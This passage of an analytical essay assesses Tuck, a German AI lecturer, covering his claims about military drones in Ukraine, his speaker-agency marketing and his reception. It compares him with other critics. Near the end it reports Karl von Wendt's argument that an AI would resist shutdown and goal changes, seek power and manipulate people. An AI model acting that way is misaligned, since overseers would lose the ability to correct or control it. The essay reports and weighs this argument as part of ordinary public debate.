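The objection applies more to how Tuck presents his subjects than to the subjects themselves. "Killer drone" and "it will kill us" are the imagery Schwarz complains about. But Premium Speakers also advertises him on less sensational topics, such as comparing new aerial photos of Gaza with old ones to find tunnel construction.

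The critics also support his claim, reported by WVXU, that technology companies, defence contractors and the US government work together. Kreowski and Lye describe decades of ties between big technology companies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and say that over about ten years the agencies and the military have moved a great deal of data into commercial clouds. This is better evidence on spying and mass data than anything in the summaries of Tuck's own work.

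In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) describes a "military-tech complex", drawing on 126 people in defence, government, think tanks and industry. However, he concludes that AI will assist commanders and soldiers, not replace them. Tuck's claim about the partnership is therefore well supported, but it doesn't follow that the partners are building a robot army that will run itself.

### What Ukraine added to his case

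*KI und der moderne Krieg* is about the war in Ukraine. Champions Speakers describes it as a study of battlefield experience with AI and its effect on the balance of power. The best public guide to its argument is probably Premium Speakers' outline of Tuck's talk on the same subject, which covers suicide drones, unmanned craft at sea and drone swarms that gather intelligence.

Some of the details in the outline look wrong. It has "15,000 special forces units" flying drones over Ukraine. At only ten soldiers per unit, that would be 150,000 special forces, so the figure probably refers to individual people or to drones. It also says "submarine drones" threaten the Russian navy, but the unmanned boats that did most of the damage to Russia's Black Sea Fleet travelled on the surface. The mistakes may be the agency's rather than Tuck's.

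The war in Ukraine nevertheless strongly supports Tuck's point that competition pushes people to let AI decide, and he didn't have this evidence in 2016. American and Israeli drones had mostly attacked opponents with weak air defences, whereas in Ukraine two large armies use drones against each other and jam each other's radio links. Developers have responded with drones that lock onto a target the pilot has picked and fly the last stretch on their own. Every drone lost to jamming was a reason to give machines a little more control, so no government had to decide to do so as a matter of principle.

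The claim in the book's subtitle that AI can defeat the Russian army is harder to defend. *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI* (Werner, 2026), a study from the German armed forces' research institute in Hamburg, draws on the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich, who argued that new technology revolutionises war only when armies also change how they fight and organise. Werner thinks the Bundeswehr, which has decided to buy drones that circle until they find a target, still treats AI too much as an add-on to traditional weapons. Russia can learn too, and at the end of 2025 its army was still fighting in Ukraine with large numbers of its own drones.

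Tuck's two books also seem to be in tension. His argument in the later one relies on AI doing what Ukrainian commanders want, but in the earlier one he fears AI will act in ways nobody wants. He can consistently believe both if the fear is about much more capable systems in the future, but then he needs to explain at what point a useful weapon becomes uncontrollable. No public description of either book includes such an explanation.

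### The talks on international rules

When Grünwald and Kehl wrote in 2020, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years and still disagreed widely. Some wanted a ban, while others thought existing law was enough. Many campaigners and several states supported "meaningful human control", which requires a person to have adequate information about an attack, actively start it, and be accountable for the result. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement can sometimes make an attack more precise.

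There was still no prospect of a ban when Kreowski and Lye wrote, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They blamed the failure of the talks on opposition from Russia, the United States and many other states.

Without a treaty on autonomous weapons, the general law of war still applies to them, as it does to any weapon. Even a strict treaty might not cover most of what Tuck describes, because people fire the remote-controlled drones and approve the target lists, and mass surveillance isn't a weapon.

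### Does misuse show that AI will turn on people?

These examples give little support to Tuck's separate claim that AI itself will turn against humanity. A system that identifies dissidents for a dictator is doing what its owner wants, and so is a drone that hits the house its pilot chose. Such cases could be just as common even if AI never disobeyed anyone.

Military AI makes one step of the extinction argument easier to defend. An AI that had turned on people would need weapons and information about where people are, and armies are connecting both to software. But access to these would not give an AI a reason to attack people.

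Another danger is nuclear war by mistake, which could happen without a cruel government or a rebellious machine. *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (Marischka, 2026) reviews a book by the German AI researcher Karl Hans Bläsius, who fears such a war and warns less about AI as such than about the current arms build-up. Bläsius argues that an event whose probability stays above zero is certain to happen eventually.

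That is true if the risk stays constant. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such war within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would stay below 2%, even though the yearly risk would never reach zero. So a catastrophe is not inevitable if governments can keep reducing the risk. A false alarm could start such a war without the AI wanting anything, if the officer on duty had only a few minutes and trusted the screen.

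## How he has been received and what part he plays in the German debate

Hardly anyone in Germany seems to have argued with Tuck in public. *Java Spektrum* reviewed his book in 2017 and several outlets interviewed him, but there is no printed exchange in which he answers an objection. Nearly all the praise on record comes from people who hired him.

### Interviewers, reviewers and satisfied customers

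The best hint of how interviewers approached Tuck comes from American radio. When WVXU announced its 2019 interview, it said he would explain why he sees AI as a threat and discuss "whether it's already too late to do anything about it". Asking that takes the threat for granted, though the host may have pressed him harder on air.

The novelist Karl von Wendt, who also warns that AI could destroy humanity, was challenged much harder than Tuck in a 2024 exchange with Reinhard Heil, who studies the consequences of technology in Karlsruhe. Von Wendt said that Germany hardly took the subject seriously. Heil disagreed, since the German Ethics Council, technology assessment institutes and campaign groups had all studied the risks of AI. Von Wendt then narrowed his claim to uncontrollable AI, and Heil agreed. Heil also raised the columnist Sascha Lobo's suspicion that AI companies like talk of future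 dangers because it distracts from present ones, and he asked whether the whole scenario belonged to science fiction. The exchange let readers see which parts of von Wendt's case held up, but Tuck's readers have had nothing similar to help them judge his.

The agencies don't quote any reviews. The hosts' testimonials that Premium Speakers prints are mostly about Tuck's performance. The asset manager Aramea reports that "humor did not come up short", although Tuck's best-known talk is about extinction. AI Speakers Agency gives him an average client rating of 9.2, presumably out of ten, but doesn't say how many clients voted. So Tuck is probably very good on stage, but an audience of investors is in no special position to judge whether he is right about AI.

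Another problem with the coverage in *Der Aktionär* is that the magazine and Tuck's publisher, Plassen, belong to the same company, Börsenmedien AG. Key to Bavaria's business directory entry, *Börsenmedien AG*, lists 71 staff in Kulmbach, so people at the magazine and the publisher very likely know each other. The magazine's advertising rate card, *2026 Mediadaten PRINT DA*, also has a section for Plassen books and gives the combined readership of the company's titles as 810,000 in 2023. A friendly article in the magazine could have sold a lot of books, and the company would have earned money on each one.

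### How large the audience was, and how German

The video of the Hamburg talk is Tuck's one big success with the public. CSA Speakers put it at 1.5 million views in a profile written soon after the book came out. The count was above 2.7 million by July 2019, and London Speaker Bureau and most other agencies now say more than five million.

Roughly half of the views therefore came in the first two and a half years, at about 90,000 a month. If the total is still about five million, the average since then has been below 30,000 a month, even though AI became widely discussed in that period because of ChatGPT. The agencies may not have updated the total, in which case the drop was smaller.

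One person can account for several views, and most of the viewers were probably not German. Tuck spoke in English, the English-language Islamic website IslamiCity reposted the video, and someone on Amara gave it a Dutch title meaning "Who survives AI?". YouTube doesn't publish a breakdown of views by country. If one view in ten came from Germany, that would be half a million views, which is a lot for a lecture but less than the audience of Tagesthemen on an ordinary evening.

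Even if each of the talk's five million views had come from a different person in Germany, only about 6% of the population would have seen it. A typical German audience therefore can't "arrive already knowing the argument", as Speakers Associates, another agency, tells clients his audiences do.

Premium Speakers calls Tuck's book *Evolution ohne uns* a bestseller in Germany and says it also came out in China. It adds that the German defence ministry bought 10,000 copies and distributed them to the armed forces, a claim Champions Speakers repeats. No bestseller list, publisher's figure or ministry statement independently confirms the bestseller claim or the ministry's order.

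The order is conceivable, since armies do buy books for training, and with about 180,000 soldiers in the Bundeswehr it would come to one copy for every eighteen. The claim is also specific enough that the ministry could easily deny it. But the agencies all get their material from the same man, so three of them repeating the number is little better evidence than one.

Speakers Associates, a speakers' bureau, goes further and says in its promotional copy that the German defence establishment treats Tuck's framing as "a serious internal reference, not bureau copy". A purchase of the book would show that somebody in the ministry thought soldiers should read it, but not that they did or that anybody changed a plan because of it.

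### Who pays him, and what they hear

Tuck's customers are mostly institutions with money and a professional interest in AI. The agencies list private banks, medical conferences, police forces, armies and the World Bank, and AI Speakers Agency adds Deloitte and Vodafone. Most book him to speak to staff or clients, who didn't choose him and probably won't hear a researcher reply.

Tuck's talks have become friendlier to AI, at least in the advertising. The current outline of his health talk credits AI with finding life-saving patterns in medical data. His farming talk features LettuceBot, a tractor-drawn machine that examines each plant and sprays only the ones that need it. The manufacturer estimates that this could cut the use of dangerous substances to a thousandth, and Tuck expects resistance from the pesticide industry. The outline of his stock market talk includes the unqualified claim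 that "AI is the better broker".

He (or his agency) exaggerates the benefits of AI much as he does the dangers. The outline says a small Canadian data company detected Covid-19 four weeks before the World Health Organization. The company, BlueDot, warned its clients on 31 December 2019, about four weeks before the WHO declared an international emergency but only days before the WHO's first public notice. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed the disease earlier still. The outline also says that the retina can show early signs of leprosy and the feet can show signs of a coming heart attack. Somebody seems to have swapped the two, since leprosy often numbs the feet, and researchers have used AI to estimate heart risk from pictures of the retina.

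Tuck seems to have believed in the benefits of AI all along, and there is little evidence that he has changed his mind about the technology. The older CSA Speakers list included darker topics, but it also offered a talk on how AI was revolutionising medicine. This belief is compatible with his warnings, because a technology can cure diseases for twenty years and then become uncontrollable.

A commercial explanation seems more likely. A health insurer like Viactiv has little obvious reason to book an hour-long talk on human extinction. Speakers Associates, which markets Tuck to company boards, presents yet another version of his warning, in which the problem is that executives approve systems they can't check. Its profile of him still includes the alarming claim that "code writes its own next version", but the proposed remedy is now better oversight by the board. That message is more useful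 to a bank than a warning of extinction, and much closer to what Tuck could learn as a reporter.

### What German AI researchers thought of such warnings

A year before Tuck's book came out, Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), said in an interview with the IT weekly *Computerwoche* that the idea of AI breaking loose and threatening humanity was science fiction. He also complained that people with no scientific standing among AI researchers kept raising exaggerated expectations with popular books and articles.

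Wahlster's complaint covers anyone who oversells what AI can do, whether as a promise or a threat. That description fits Tuck fairly well, though Wahlster wasn't speaking of him. The interviewer then brought up the American inventor Ray Kurzweil as a "sceptic" who gets a lot of attention, an odd label for someone who mostly looks forward to superintelligence.

His worry was partly practical. In the United States, inflated hopes for AI had repeatedly ended in disappointment and deep cuts to research funding, and he thought Germany had escaped these "AI winters" by keeping its expectations realistic. While a lecturer has an interest in alarm, he had his own interest in calm as the head of a large research institute.

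Questioning Tuck's standing doesn't refute his warnings, and Wahlster's actual reasons for disagreeing are now outdated. He argued that AI systems hadn't reached even preschool level in everyday intelligence and could barely handle vague problems or social situations. That was accurate in 2015, but it poorly describes systems that hold long conversations and write most of the software at leading AI companies. Wahlster may still turn out to be right that AI won't escape human control, but he would need a new argument.

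On one point Wahlster was close to Tuck. He wanted every self-learning system to be able to explain its recommendations, and the description of Tuck's Hamburg talk includes a complaint about systems that can't. Wahlster's example was a nuclear power station where the software recommends an emergency shutdown. He said the operators shouldn't carry it out if they don't understand the software's explanation at all. This is a strange example, since an unnecessary shutdown is usually far less dangerous than a missed one, but it shows how much weight he put on human judgement.

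The sceptical view still has defenders. In a 2026 Humanistischer Pressedienst interview, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* ("Present AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"), the neuroinformatics professor Christoph von der Malsburg argues that machines can't develop real autonomy unless they are rooted in a physical and social world. Someone who agrees with him can reject Tuck's extinction argument and still accept nearly everything Tuck says about drones and surveillance.

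### Karl von Wendt's version of the same warning

Von Wendt is the most natural person to compare with Tuck, because he also warns a general German audience that AI could wipe out humanity and writes popular books, including novels under the name Karl Olsberg. But he earned a doctorate on AI in 1988 and founded several companies in the field, so Wahlster's complaint would apply less to him.

He also used the evolutionary argument before Tuck did. His 2010 non-fiction book *Schöpfung außer Kontrolle* ("Creation out of control") claims, according to BookBeat's blurb, that technology develops by the same evolutionary principle as life and that humans may be helping the machines into power. Tuck's central image was therefore not new to German readers in 2016.

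By the time he spoke to Heil, von Wendt was using a much better argument, which compared AI to a builder. He said it is hard to tell a builder exactly what you want, the builder would like to do as little as possible for the money, and some defects only show up years later. These problems are worse with AI, he said, because people understand it less well than they understand builders and can't take it to court.

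Von Wendt then said that an AI would have an incentive to resist being switched off, the step missing from the public accounts of Tuck's case. By the same reasoning, he said, it would resist any change to its goal and try to gain power. It wouldn't need to match humans at everything to do this. He said that such an AI might be unable to fry an egg and still be dangerous if it was good enough at manipulating people who can.

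This argument has weak points too. Von Wendt said he could describe a disastrous solution for nearly any goal Heil could name, but a system wouldn't necessarily choose that solution. He also conceded that GPT-4 and Gemini, the leading models at the time, did not yet make long-term plans and pursue them. That limitation is less reassuring now that companies sell AI agents that work through long tasks on their own.

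The two men also rely on different sources. Von Wendt cites Yoshua Bengio's published estimates of when human-level AI might arrive and two joint appeals that scientists signed in 2023. Readers can look these up and disagree with them. He describes himself as part of an international community concerned with AI risk, and he runs a blog on the subject. Tuck draws on drone bases and on sources in intelligence services, which readers can't check, and none of his agency biographies mentions a safety researcher or a safety organisation.

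Von Wendt also makes a specific proposal. He would pause the development of general-purpose AI and put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which he considers incapable of escaping control. The only proposal in the description of Tuck's talk is that it is time to consider how and when to use AI, which is too vague to base a law on.

### Whom the German media ask now

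No German researcher, politician or AI safety campaigner seems to have cited Tuck, although a mention in a speech or a local newspaper would be easy to miss. German publications trace the warning to other people. *(Un)ergründlich*, a paper on AI and public order, attributes the story of a threatening superintelligence to Bostrom and says that Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking amplified it. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education opened the 2018 AI issue of its journal, APuZ, with an American engineer who had founded a church to worship a future AI, and remarked that many people warn of such a superintelligence while some long for it. The idea was evidently widespread two years after Tuck's book, and it came mostly from abroad.

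Since then, journalists have been able to ask the researchers directly. Handelsblatt (2026) interviewed Stuart Russell, the British computer scientist, who said he began to take the question of control seriously during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. He said his field had no real roadmap to machines at least equal to humans in every respect, but he could see that one might be taking shape. Russell says there are now first answers, including a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits people, so editors who want a warning can get one from him along with a research programme.

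Nate Soares makes the blunter claim that AI would kill everyone. In 2016, Tuck had to persuade people that anyone was even trying to build general AI or superintelligence. In the interview that acTVism published in German, Soares points out that the leading AI companies were founded to build it and say so openly.

Television talk shows have also taken up the risks of AI, but there is no sign of Tuck on them. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the host Markus Lanz had a researcher, Hans Uszkoreit, debate the risks with an ethicist and a digital expert. Tuck, who once ran a late-evening news programme, would have been an obvious guest ten years earlier.

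He hasn't retired. He spoke at the police trade fair in Leipzig in April 2025, and Speakers Associates is taking bookings for 2027.
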